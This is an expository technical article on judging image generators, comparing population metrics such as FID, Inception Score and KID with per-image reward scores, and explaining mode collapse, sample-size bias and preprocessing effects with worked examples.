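# Judging image generators by sets of images or one image at a time: FID, Inception Score and reward models

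## What is being judged: a set of images or a single image

An image generator makes new pictures, usually from a written prompt. People score generators in two ways. The first is to generate several thousand images, compute statistics over the whole set and, in most cases, compare them with the same statistics for real photographs. This kind of score is a population metric, and the best-known examples are the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) and the Inception Score. The second is to give each image its own score, called a per-sample reward, and report the average. These scores often come from a network trained on people's choices between pairs of pictures. *Assessing Sample Quality via the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2024) makes the same distinction between "model-wise" and "instance-wise" metrics, and adds that a metric computed on a set does not evaluate any individual image in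 it.

### A generator is a probability distribution

A generator can produce many different images for one prompt, some more often than others. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution $p(x \mid c)$ over images $x$ given a prompt $c$. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song et al., 2025) describes training as an attempt to bring this distribution close to the unknown one from which a finite set of real examples was drawn. Generating an image means drawing one sample from the trained distribution.

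For many generators, nobody can efficiently compute the probability of a given image. Even where this is possible, the result can mislead. Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018) point out in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* that a model can assign high likelihood to real data and still make poor images, or assign low likelihood and make good ones. Evaluators therefore judge samples from the model instead.

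Most current image generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. Training begins with a process that adds random noise to real images, a little at a time, until only noise remains, and the network learns to run that process backwards. To make an image, the sampler draws an array of random numbers from a Gaussian distribution and changes it in small steps. In a flow model the network outputs a velocity $v$, and a step from time $t$ to time $t'$ is

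$$z_{t'} = z_t + (t' - t)\, v(z_t, t, c).$$

The number of function evaluations (NFE) is the number of times the network runs for one image. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used an NFE of 250 for a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

The steps can be random, with fresh noise injected along the way, or deterministic. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, showed that both versions lead to the same distribution of finished images, provided the network's estimates are exact. The network contains no randomness, so, as Ma and colleagues note, there is a fixed mapping from noise to image. The starting noise determines the image, together with any noise injected later. The probability that a generator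 produces a watercolour lighthouse is therefore the probability of drawing noise that leads to one.

### Fidelity, diversity and mode collapse

A good generator produces images that each look right (fidelity) and that together vary as much as real images do (diversity). *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) measures the two separately. Precision is the share of generated images that look like real ones, and recall is the share of real variety that the generator covers.

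A generator can do well on realism and badly on variety, or the reverse. Sajjadi and colleagues show two generators trained on handwritten digits that have nearly the same FID. One makes realistic digits but only some of the ten, while the other seems to cover all ten but draws them badly. Truncation, a common technique, deliberately trades variety for realism by restricting a generator's random inputs to a narrow region. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues truncated a face generator heavily, the faces were of high quality but much alike in colour, pose and background. At full truncation, recall was zero and precision was still high.

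Mode collapse is a severe loss of diversity in which the generator produces only a few of the kinds of image it should. The term comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older family of generators that usually turn noise into an image in one pass. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) defines it as several noise inputs leading to the same output. The tutorial describes complete collapse as rare and partial collapse as common, for instance when a model keeps producing the same colours and textures, or several views of the same dog.

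In diffusion and flow models, the early sampling steps determine most of the variety in the images. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, generated groups of images that shared part of their sampling path and measured how similar the images were. The first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity. Later steps mostly refine detail, so a model can lose variety in its early steps and still produce crisp, attractive images.

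### Why an average reward ignores lost variety

Let $r(x, c)$ be the reward of an image for a prompt. The average that papers report estimates

$$\mathbb{E}_p[r] = \int p(x \mid c)\, r(x, c)\, dx .$$

Expected reward is the average of the scores of individual images, weighted by how often the generator makes each one, and no term compares one image with another. The average is therefore at its maximum when the generator produces only the top-scoring image. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) states as a lemma that, with no restriction on the distribution, maximising expected reward collapses it onto one point. The lemma requires a single best image. If several images tie for the top score, any mixture of them is optimal, including one that contains only a single image, so the average neither penalises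 nor rewards variety among them.

A text-to-image model can collapse separately for each prompt, returning the same image every time it gets that prompt. It could still return a different image for each of ten thousand prompts, so a set with one image per prompt might look varied. An evaluator can detect the collapse only by generating several images for the same prompt.

A population metric scores the set as a whole, so the effect of adding one more watercolour depends on how many watercolours are already there. FID, for example, doesn't measure whether each image matches its prompt. If an evaluator shuffles a thousand images made for a thousand prompts, the lighthouse prompt might now have a picture of a cat. FID stays the same because the set hasn't changed, but any reward that compares each image with its prompt drops sharply.

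Researchers disagree about why training on a reward can make a generator's images too similar. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal, to raise the score of an aesthetic predictor. The images first improved and then collapsed into very similar high-reward pictures, which Clark and colleagues took as a sign of deficiencies in existing rewards. Jena and colleagues answer that the objective itself is responsible, and the algebra supports this. With a better reward, the highest-scoring picture would be better, but the optimum would still be to generate only that picture. Adding a term that depends on the rest of the set does change the optimum. The *DiverseGRPO* method does this by grouping the images made for a prompt by similarity and giving a bonus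 to those in small groups.

### A worked example

Take a generator that answers the prompt "a lighthouse at dusk" with photographs half the time and paintings half the time. Every photograph gets a reward of 0.6 and every painting 0.5. If $w$ is the share of photographs, the average reward is

$$0.6\,w + 0.5\,(1 - w) = 0.5 + 0.1\,w .$$

At $w = 0.5$ the average is 0.55. If the generator stops making paintings, the average rises to 0.60, a gain of about 9%, although no image is better than those it made before. If a paper reported only the average reward, this collapse would look like an improvement.

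A real improvement could give the same figure, for example if another method kept both kinds of image and raised the reward of each by 0.05. The table compares the two outcomes, assuming that the real images are also half photographs and half paintings and that every generated image passes for a real one.

| Generator | Photographs | Paintings | Average reward | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
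| At the start | 50%, reward 0.60 | 50%, reward 0.50 | 0.55 | 1 | 1 |
| Paintings dropped | 100%, reward 0.60 | none | 0.60 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both kinds improved | 50%, reward 0.65 | 50%, reward 0.55 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |

Recall separates the two cases, but precision does not, because every surviving image still looks real. Sajjadi and colleagues illustrate their own version of the measure with the same situation, a model that keeps one of two modes, and get the same values, 1 for precision and 0.5 for recall.

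The measure behind much generative training reacts to the same change in the opposite way. Lai and colleagues show that fitting a model by maximum likelihood amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data to the model, which in this example is

$$\tfrac12 \ln\frac{0.5}{w} + \tfrac12 \ln\frac{0.5}{1-w} .$$

If the training data are half photographs and half paintings, the KL divergence from the data to the model's output is zero when the output has the same shares, 0.51 nats when photographs make up 90% of it, and infinite when it contains no paintings. Maximising likelihood minimises this divergence, and diffusion models commonly train on a reweighted bound related to likelihood. Pretraining therefore pushes a model to cover what the data contain, and reward maximisation removes that pressure.

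The drift does not need a large gap between the kinds. Liu, Huang and colleagues model reward training as a competition between modes, in which the weight $w_k$ of mode $k$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = w_k\,(\bar r_k - \bar r),$$

where $\bar r_k$ is the mean reward of that mode and $\bar r$ the mean over all of them. For the lighthouse this becomes $dw/dt = 0.1\,w(1-w)$. The share of photographs climbs from one half to 99% after about 46 units of time. With a reward gap of 0.01 in place of 0.1 it takes ten times as long and ends in the same place. The equation is an idealisation, since it holds each mode's reward fixed and leaves out any penalty for departing from the original model. It does show why a small, steady preference is enough.

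Measurements on real models show the same pattern. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares the rewards of images made for the same prompt. They used PickScore, a model of human preferences, as the reward and rescaled its scores to run from 0 to 1.

| Version of the model | Reward | Recall | Vendi score |
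|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.17 | 1.00 | 72.7 |
| GRPO | 0.74 | 0.07 | 36.2 |
| GRPO with a penalty for leaving the base model | 0.74 | 0.08 | 39.1 |
| DRIFT, which adds incentives for diversity | 0.91 | 0.17 | 44.0 |
| CADS, a change to sampling only | 0.16 | 0.70 | 75.7 |

The Vendi score is roughly the effective number of distinct images in a set. GRPO more than quadrupled the reward but halved the Vendi score. The penalty, at the strength used here, recovered little of the lost diversity. DRIFT, the paper's proposed method, did better than plain GRPO on every column but still lost most of the base model's recall. CADS, which varies how strongly the prompt steers the sampler, raised the Vendi score but lowered the reward.

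Two models can also have nearly the same reward but different output distributions. In the *DiverseGRPO* experiments, the same Stable Diffusion model reached a PickScore of 0.881 after ordinary reward training and 0.884 after training with the diversity bonus. The two versions' FIDs, measured against images from the model before training, were 56.2 and 43.1. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a similar problem in language models whose reward improves during reinforcement learning while their answers become less varied. It argues that no quality score computed on one output at a time can reveal this, because the less varied outputs are good on the dimensions the score measures.

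### Ways of raising a reward

*CoDe* (2025) lists three main ways to increase a reward: fine-tuning, gradient-based alignment at generation time and gradient-free alignment at generation time.

- Fine-tuning changes the network's weights. The method of Clark and colleagues passes the reward's gradient back through the sampling steps into the weights, whereas GRPO needs only the reward's value.
- Gradient-based guidance leaves the weights alone and, as *RadAG* (2026) sets out, adds the reward's gradient to the sampler's update at each step, so that the half-finished image moves towards a higher score.
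- Gradient-free search tries several random noises and keeps the ones whose images score best. Its simplest form is best-of-N, which *Guided Trajectory Optimization with Sparse Scaling for Test-Time Diffusion* (2026) counts among the early methods of this kind.

Gradient-free search is the hardest of these to judge by intuition. It leaves the network unchanged, and the base model could have made every image it returns. But the search may return those images in different proportions than the base model would, and the average reward cannot show whether it does, because the search raises that average by construction.

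How much variety matters depends on what the generator is for. Someone who wants one good poster may lose nothing if the model would have drawn nearly the same poster again. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* remarks that mode collapse often limited GANs to tasks where a small number of distinct outputs is acceptable. A designer who asks for twenty different drafts needs variety, and so does a laboratory that generates images to train a classifier. An evaluator therefore needs to know which scores measure whether a given image is good and fits its prompt, which measure whether the images as a set cover what they should, and which show whether a new method has improved the images rather than only made them less varied.

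## Computing the Inception Score and FID

The Inception Score and FID both use Inception v3, a neural network trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs to sort pictures into 1,000 classes. To compute either score, an evaluator runs every generated image through the network. The Inception Score uses the network's output, a probability for each class. FID uses the layer just before the output, which produces 2,048 numbers, called features, for each picture.

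### The Inception Score

In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016), Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues asked paid annotators to tell generated images from real ones. The results changed drastically once the annotators got feedback on their mistakes. The team proposed the Inception Score as an automatic alternative to human evaluation.

It rests on two expectations. A picture with a clear object in it should get a confident prediction, and a varied set of pictures should get predictions spread over many classes. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to class $y$ for image $x$, and let $p(y)$ be the average of these predictions over all generated images. The score is

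$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big), \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)} .$$

The KL divergence is zero when the prediction for an image equals the average prediction, and it grows as the two become more different. The exponential only makes the values easier to compare.

Suppose there are two classes, cat and dog. For half the images the classifier gives 0.9 to cat and 0.1 to dog, and for the other half it gives 0.1 and 0.9. The average prediction is 0.5 for each class, so every image has a divergence of

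$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368,$$

and the score is $\exp(0.368)$, about 1.45. The table sets this beside three other generators.

| Predictions (cat / dog) | Average prediction | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| Every image 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 |
| Every image 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 1 |
| Half 0.9 / 0.1, half 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.45 |
| Half 1 / 0, half 0 / 1 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 2 |

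The generator in the first row makes pictures that the classifier cannot recognise, and the one in the second row makes only cats. Both get the lowest possible score. Barratt and Sharma (2018) explain this in *A Note on the Inception Score* by showing that the logarithm of the score equals the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. In the worked example, this is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. With 1,000 classes, the score ranges from 1 to 1,000.

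Real photographs affect the Inception Score only through the classifier's training, which causes trouble when the generator draws something other than ImageNet's classes. In *Demystifying MMD GANs*, Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) computed the score for real photographs of bedrooms and got 2.36. One of their bedroom generators scored 3.46, although its FID was 122, which is very poor. They concluded that the Inception Score was meaningless for that dataset.

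The Inception Score also depends on each image only through its class prediction. A generator that cycles through 1,000 images, one for each class, gets the maximum score of 1,000 if the classifier is certain of every image's class. Variety within a class doesn't raise the score. Barratt and Sharma built a generator of this kind by starting from random pixels and adjusting each image until the classifier was sure of its class, moving on to the next class each time. The images were meaningless patterns, but they scored 986. When they started from a GAN's output instead, the images scored 900 and looked no more natural than before the adjustment. Real ImageNet photographs scored about 64 with the same kind of network. A generator that had memorised a suitable part of its training data would also score very well.

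### The FID formula

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced FID to bring real images into the comparison. They took the 2,048 features of every real and every generated image and computed two statistics for each set. The first is the mean, a list of 2,048 averages. The second is the covariance matrix, which has the variance of each feature on its diagonal and the covariance of every pair of features elsewhere. With $m$ and $C$ for the generated images and $m_w$ and $C_w$ for the real ones,

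$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m - m_w\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C + C_w - 2\,(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\big).$$

The first term is the squared distance between the two averages. It grows when the generated images differ consistently from the real ones. In the second term, Tr means the sum of the diagonal entries, so $\mathrm{Tr}(C)$ and $\mathrm{Tr}(C_w)$ are the total variances of the two sets. The part with the matrix square root measures how closely the two patterns of variation match. The second term is zero if and only if the covariance matrices are equal.

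The "Fréchet" in FID refers to the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. According to *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026), his 1906 thesis defined a distance between curves, and a 1957 paper took up Paul Lévy's proposal for a distance between probability distributions. To compute the distance between distributions, each draw from one is paired with a draw from the other so that the average gap is as small as possible. If the gaps are squared before averaging, the smallest average is the square of the Wasserstein-2 distance. FID is this squared distance between two Gaussians, one fitted to each set of features.

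A Gaussian is fully determined by its mean and covariance, so the fit keeps 2,048 averages and about 2.1 million distinct variances and covariances. It discards everything else about the features, such as skewness, heavy tails and separate clusters. Heusel and colleagues used only the first two moments for practical reasons, and chose the Gaussian because it has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given mean and covariance. It describes Inception features inaccurately, because, as Bińkowski and colleagues point out, the features are never negative and about 2% of them are exactly zero.

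With a single feature the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{FID} = (\mu - \mu_w)^2 + (\sigma - \sigma_w)^2,$$

where $\mu$ is a mean and $\sigma$ a standard deviation. Let the real feature follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Generated feature | Mean | Standard deviation | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same spread, shifted | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Same centre, half the spread | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
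| Always −1 or +1, equally often | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first generator has the wrong mean but the same spread as the real images, while the second has the right mean but only half the spread. Both have an FID of 0.25, so an evaluator cannot tell from the FID alone which fault occurred. The third generator has an FID of zero, even though it never produces a value near the centre, where real values are most common.

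FID gets worse when a generator collapses onto one kind of image, even if the collapse raises the average reward. In the lighthouse example, the real set is half photographs and half paintings. If photographs have a feature value of +1 and paintings −1, the real set has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When photographs make up 90% of the generator's output, the output has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.6, so the FID is 0.8² + (1 − 0.6)² = 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. When the generator produces only photographs, the FID is 2.

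The FID depends on the covariances as well as the variances. Suppose two features each have variance 1 and the same mean in both sets, but have a correlation of 0.8 in real photographs, as blue sky and sand might. If they are uncorrelated in the generated images, the FID is 0.42, even though each feature matches on its own.

To test FID, Heusel and colleagues damaged photographs of celebrities in six ways, such as blurring them, adding noise or black rectangles, and replacing some faces with ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily with all six kinds of damage, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or, in the worst case, moved the wrong way. When Bińkowski and colleagues repeated the experiment, the Inception Score tracked the damage better than it had in the original. A firmer reason to prefer FID is that it compares generated images with real ones.

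### From images to a published number

Computing an FID involves several choices, each of which can change the score by as much as a new method does.

The evaluator first chooses a reference set of real images. Heusel and colleagues compared 50,000 generated images with all the training images, so a generator that copied its training images would score close to zero. Bińkowski and colleagues used held-out test images for some datasets. They also computed the FID between sets of real images, which helps in interpreting a generator's score. In their setup, a test set of real bedrooms had an FID of 2.49, so a generator with an FID of 3 would have scored almost as well as real images.

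JPEG compression also affects FID. In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) saved photographs of faces as JPEG files at the common quality setting of 75 and compared them with uncompressed copies. People can hardly see the difference, but the FID was 21, while StyleGAN2, a strong face generator, scores about 3 on the same data. Compression can also lower FID. The photographs in the LSUN Churches dataset were already JPEG files, and a StyleGAN2 model trained on them scored 4.00. Slightly compressing the generated images lowered the score to 3.48. Rounding pixel values to whole numbers, however, changed FID by less than 0.01.

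Next the evaluator resizes every image to 299 by 299 pixels, the input size for Inception. To shrink an image, good software such as the Python imaging library PIL first averages neighbouring pixels over an area that grows with the amount of shrinking. The resizing functions in the widely used PyTorch and TensorFlow versions of FID averaged over a small fixed area instead, which leaves jagged edges and false patterns, known as aliasing.

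Parmar and colleagues measured the effect of resizing on face images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The first column of scores below compares real photographs with the same photographs resized differently. The second compares StyleGAN2's faces, resized by the method in that row, with real faces resized by PIL's bicubic method. The third compares StyleGAN2's faces with real faces when both are resized by the method in that row.

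| Resizing method | Real against the same real photos | StyleGAN2, real set resized by PIL bicubic | StyleGAN2, both sets resized alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIL bicubic | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| PIL bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| TensorFlow bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| PyTorch bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| Nearest pixel, no averaging | 7.43 | 10.67 | 2.68 |

One generator's score thus ranges from 2.68 to 10.67 depending on the resizing, while recent methods on this dataset typically differ by less than one point. Most of the variation comes from resizing the two sets differently, which can easily happen when a team downloads precomputed statistics for the real images and processes its generated images with another library. Using the same method for both sets doesn't remove the problem, because methods that produce jagged images give slightly lower scores. Parmar and colleagues conclude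 that aliasing makes FID less sensitive to real differences. In their tests, changing the resizing method sometimes changed which model, or which saved stage of one model's training, scored best.

Many researchers also shrink their training images, which changes what the generator learns. Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on faces shrunk to 256 pixels by four methods and scored each model with the same FID code. The scores ran from 4.82 for the crudest method to 6.21 for the correct one. The lower, better score may mean only that the generator had easier images to imitate. To remove the differences in scoring, though not those in training data, they released clean-fid, a standard implementation with precomputed statistics for common datasets.

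The feature network is usually Inception v3, and scores depend on its exact weights. Barratt and Sharma computed the Inception Score of 50,000 real images from CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. They got 9.74 with the PyTorch version of the network and 10.85 with the Keras version, though the two classify ImageNet almost equally well. Using a different network changes the scale of FID, and researchers disagree about which features best match human judgments.

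The last choice is the generator's sampling settings, especially guidance, which sets how strongly the prompt or class label steers each sampling step. Stronger guidance usually makes images clearer and closer to the prompt but less varied. The Inception Score tends to keep rising with guidance, while FID falls at first and then rises. Suppose, for a single feature, that weak guidance leaves the mean off by 0.5 with the correct spread of 1, moderate guidance leaves it off by 0.2 with a spread of 0.8, and strong guidance corrects the mean but cuts the spread to 0.5. The FIDs are 0.25, 0.08 and 0.25. Weak and strong guidance get the same score, one because of the mean and the other because of the spread. A paper that reports only its best setting doesn't show how the score changes with guidance. A fair comparison uses the best guidance found for each method, or reports each method's scores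 across a range of settings.

### Why a small sample raises FID

FID also depends on how many images the generator makes. Fewer images give a higher score on average, even if the generator is perfect.

A perfect generator with one standard normal feature has a true FID of zero. The mean of $n$ generated values differs slightly from the true mean, and the squared difference averages $1/n$. The standard deviation is also slightly off, which adds about $1/(2n)$. Both terms are squares, so the errors cannot cancel, and the expected score is about $1.5/n$ instead of zero.

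The problem grows quickly with the number of features, because every entry of the covariance matrix has its own error. For $d$ independent features with variance 1, the errors in the covariance add about

$$\frac{d(d+1)}{4n}$$

to the score. Inception's covariance matrix is 2,048 by 2,048, and 50,000 images have to supply estimates for all of its 2.1 million distinct entries. With 2,048 images or fewer, the sample has no variance at all in at least one direction, however varied the generator is. In practice the excess is smaller than the formula suggests, since many Inception features vary little and their variances are very uneven. It is still large. Bińkowski and colleagues compared the training and test images of CIFAR-10, two sets of real photographs from the same source. With 10,000 images the FID was about 8.1 and still falling.

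A constant excess would do no harm in a comparison. But the excess depends on the generator. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that the expected score from $N$ images is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{FID}_N] \approx \mathrm{FID}_\infty + \frac{K}{N},$$

where $\mathrm{FID}_\infty$ is the score from unlimited images and $K$ differs from one generator to another. They trained two GANs of identical design separately and plotted both scores against sample size. At one size the first GAN was better, and at another the second was. The Inception Score has the opposite bias. It comes out too low, again by an amount that depends on the generator. The usual practice of splitting 50,000 images into groups and averaging the groups' scores makes this worse. In a test by Barratt and Sharma the score was 9.91 for the undivided set and 9.81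 for twenty groups.

With a small sample, the bias in FID can favor a generator that has lost a little variety, which is one of the faults FID is supposed to catch. For the features with variance 1, if the generator has the right mean but a standard deviation of $s$, the covariance errors add about $s\,d(d+1)/(4n)$ to its FID, so a less varied generator gets a smaller excess. With 2,048 features and 10,000 images, a generator whose standard deviation is 2.5% too small has a true FID of 1.28, against 0 for a perfect one, but the perfect generator scores more than a point worse on average.

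More images reduce the error but do not guarantee the right order. Bińkowski and colleagues simulated two models with 2,048 features, and the FID computed from 50,000 samples reliably ranked the worse one first. Repeating the calculation doesn't reveal the mistake, because the scores hardly vary from run to run. For example, Chong and Forsyth computed the FID of StyleGAN, the predecessor of StyleGAN2, 50 times from 50,000 images and got 4.33 with a standard deviation of 0.04. The small standard deviation shows that the result is repeatable, but it doesn't measure how much the limited number of images inflates the score.

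Newer measurements suggest that comparing good models at the usual sample size can be reliable, although Chong and Forsyth conclude that no comparison at a fixed number of images is. Chen, Li and colleagues tested seven ImageNet generators of several types in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (October 2026), using 300,000 images from each to estimate the true score. With 50,000 images, the ordinary FID was off by 0.63 on average, and this error had a standard deviation of only 0.03 across generators. FID would therefore rank two such models correctly if their true scores differed by half a point, but might not if they differed by 0.05. With 10,000 images the error was 3.59, so the same generator will look about three points worse in a paper that uses 10,000 images than in one that uses 50,000.

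Chong and Forsyth's remedy is to compute FID at several sample sizes, plot the scores against $1/N$, fit a straight line and read off the value where $1/N$ reaches zero. In the simplest version the evaluator splits the images into one group of $N/3$ and another of $2N/3$, doubles the score of the larger group and subtracts the score of the smaller. If the excess is $a/n$ for a group of $n$ images, the subtraction removes it:

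$$2 \cdot \frac{3a}{2N} - \frac{3a}{N} = 0 .$$

For Gaussian features and a known reference distribution, Chen and colleagues proved that the excess of the ordinary formula grows as $d^2/n$ in the worst case, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of images. The number of images needed for a given accuracy therefore grows as $d^2$. The straight-line method reduces this to $d^{1.5}$. Their estimator, Relative Taylor Debiasing (RTD), needs a number of images proportional to $d$, and they proved that no method can do better. RTD uses some of the images to estimate the covariance roughly, then calculates a series of corrections from separate batches of the remaining images, so that no batch's errors are multiplied by themselves. A second method, VALE, fits a curve instead of a straight line and gives less weight to the noisier points.

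The table shows each method's average error across the seven generators, measured against RTD's own estimate from 300,000 images. For VALE, it uses the version that fits terms in $1/N$ and $1/N^2$.

| Generated images | Ordinary FID | Straight line | VALE | RTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.59 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 101.6 |
| 20,000 | 1.72 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| 30,000 | 1.11 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
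| 50,000 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Chen and colleagues recommend RTD at 50,000 images and VALE at 10,000, where RTD breaks down. They used RTD to estimate the true score, which might favour RTD, but it also came first at 50,000 images when they estimated the true score with the straight-line method. The straight-line method does poorly when the number of features is large relative to the sample. On simulated data with 5,000 features, 100,000 samples and a true distance of 5, the ordinary formula gave 37.9, the straight-line method −9.1 and RTD 4.9.

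All these corrections took two seconds or less per score, which is negligible compared with the time needed to generate the images. VALE with 10,000 images is therefore attractive when each image takes a lot of compute, as when a search discards most of what it generates. The theory assumes Gaussian features, and the experiments cover only ImageNet models, so evaluators using other images should check that the corrected score stays stable as the sample grows.

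### KID, an unbiased alternative

No formula can give an unbiased estimate of FID from a finite sample, as Bińkowski and colleagues proved. They proposed a different distance on the same Inception features, the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which does have an unbiased estimator. It starts from a similarity between two feature vectors, called a kernel:

$$k(x, y) = \Big(\tfrac{1}{d}\, x^{\mathsf T} y + 1\Big)^3 .$$

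With generated features $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and real features $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the estimate is

$$\mathrm{KID} = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(x_i, x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(y_i, y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j).$$

The first term is the average similarity between two different generated images, and the second is the same for real images. The formula adds these and subtracts twice the average similarity between a generated image and a real one. If the two sets come from the same distribution, the terms cancel in expectation. Each term is a plain average over pairs, so it is unbiased at any sample size. The first two averages leave out pairs of an image with itself, because including them would push the score up.

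With one feature, multiplying out the cube shows what KID compares. Writing $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$ for the averages of $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$, and $\Delta$ for the difference between the two sets, the true distance is

$$3\,(\Delta M_1)^2 + 3\,(\Delta M_2)^2 + (\Delta M_3)^2 .$$

KID therefore responds to skewness, which FID ignores, as well as to the mean and variance. It also doesn't assume that the features are Gaussian. But the feature that is always −1 or +1 has the same first three moments as a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so KID between the two is zero, just as FID is. KID also combines different faults into a single number.

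KID is an unbiased estimate, so it sometimes falls below zero when the true distance is zero. *M3-Score* (2026) uses a related kernel distance to evaluate generators of radiology images and sets negative estimates to zero. This introduces a slight upward bias when the true distance is close to zero.

The time needed to compute KID grows with the square of the number of images, so Bińkowski and colleagues averaged it over 100 random subsets of 1,000 images each. KID values are small, and many papers multiply them by 1,000. They are also noisier than FID relative to their size. For one bedroom generator, the standard deviation was about 1% of the FID (0.28 for an FID of 31.95) and about 7% of the KID (0.002 for a KID of 0.028). Chong and Forsyth suspect that this noise is why few researchers had adopted KID. But a KID error bar describes the whole sampling error, whereas an FID error bar leaves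 out the bias.

KID's estimate is unbiased at any sample size, but preprocessing errors can still distort it. In resizing tests by Parmar and colleagues, the mismatch that raised StyleGAN2's FID from 2.98 to 7.45 also raised its KID, multiplied by 1,000, from 0.51 to 5.15.

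## What FID misses and which population metric to use instead

Even with enough images and consistent preprocessing, FID misses some differences between real and generated images, because Inception's features don't capture all of them and FID compares only the mean and covariance of those features. Other population metrics fix particular faults but usually introduce others.

### Inception's features follow ImageNet's classes

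Inception was trained to tell ImageNet's 1,000 classes apart, so its features need not keep details that don't help with that task. ImageNet has no class for people, for example, yet researchers routinely use FID to compare face generators.

In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) mapped which parts of a generated face affect FID. They computed FID's statistics from 49,999 generated faces, added one more picture and traced the gradient of FID back to that picture. The most influential areas usually lay outside the face, on the seat belt, bow tie or other object that Inception rated the most likely class.

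The team then lowered FID without changing any images. They generated 250,000 faces with StyleGAN2 and used an optimiser to weight each face so that the weighted mean and covariance of their features matched those of the real photographs as closely as possible. Drawing 50,000 faces according to these weights lowered FID from 5.30 to 1.78, which would count as a breakthrough if a new generator had achieved it. But faces with large and small weights looked equally realistic, and Fréchet distances on other networks' features fell much less.

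| Images | FID (Inception) | Change in FID | ResNet-50 features | SwAV features | CLIP features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 5.30 → 1.78 | −66% | −37% | −13% | −4% |
| Cats | 8.25 → 3.05 | −63% | −42% | −9% | −11% |
| Cars | 5.65 → 2.11 | −63% | −33% | −10% | −5% |
| Places | 12.96 → 3.59 | −72% | −39% | −17% | −11% |
| Dogs | 10.25 → 5.92 | −42% | −17% | −6% | −5% |

ResNet-50 is another ImageNet classifier, while SwAV learned from photographs without their labels and CLIP learned to match images with captions. With SwAV and CLIP, the distance never fell by more than 17%, so most of the apparent gain exists only in the features of ImageNet classifiers. KID, which also uses Inception, showed the same false improvement as FID.

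The same thing can happen by accident. A GAN learns from a discriminator, a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones, and Projected FastGAN uses an ImageNet classifier inside its discriminator. It had about the same FID and recall as StyleGAN2 but made faces with many more distortions. StyleGAN2 scored clearly better on the Fréchet distance computed with CLIP features, and people also preferred it. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues think the classifier taught Projected FastGAN's generator to reproduce the ImageNet-like details of the training photographs.

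### FID and human judges

Early studies found that FID agreed reasonably well with people's judgements of realism, but a much larger study did not. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, collected 207,000 judgements from more than 1,000 paid participants. They looked at one picture at a time, either a training photograph or the output of one of 41 generators, and said whether it was real. The human error rate is the share of pictures they got wrong, so a generator with a higher rate makes more convincing images.

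Diffusion models had the highest error rates on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and bedroom photographs, and tied with GANs on faces, but GANs often had the lower FID. Outside CIFAR-10, the simplest of the four datasets, no common metric computed on Inception features correlated strongly with human judgement.

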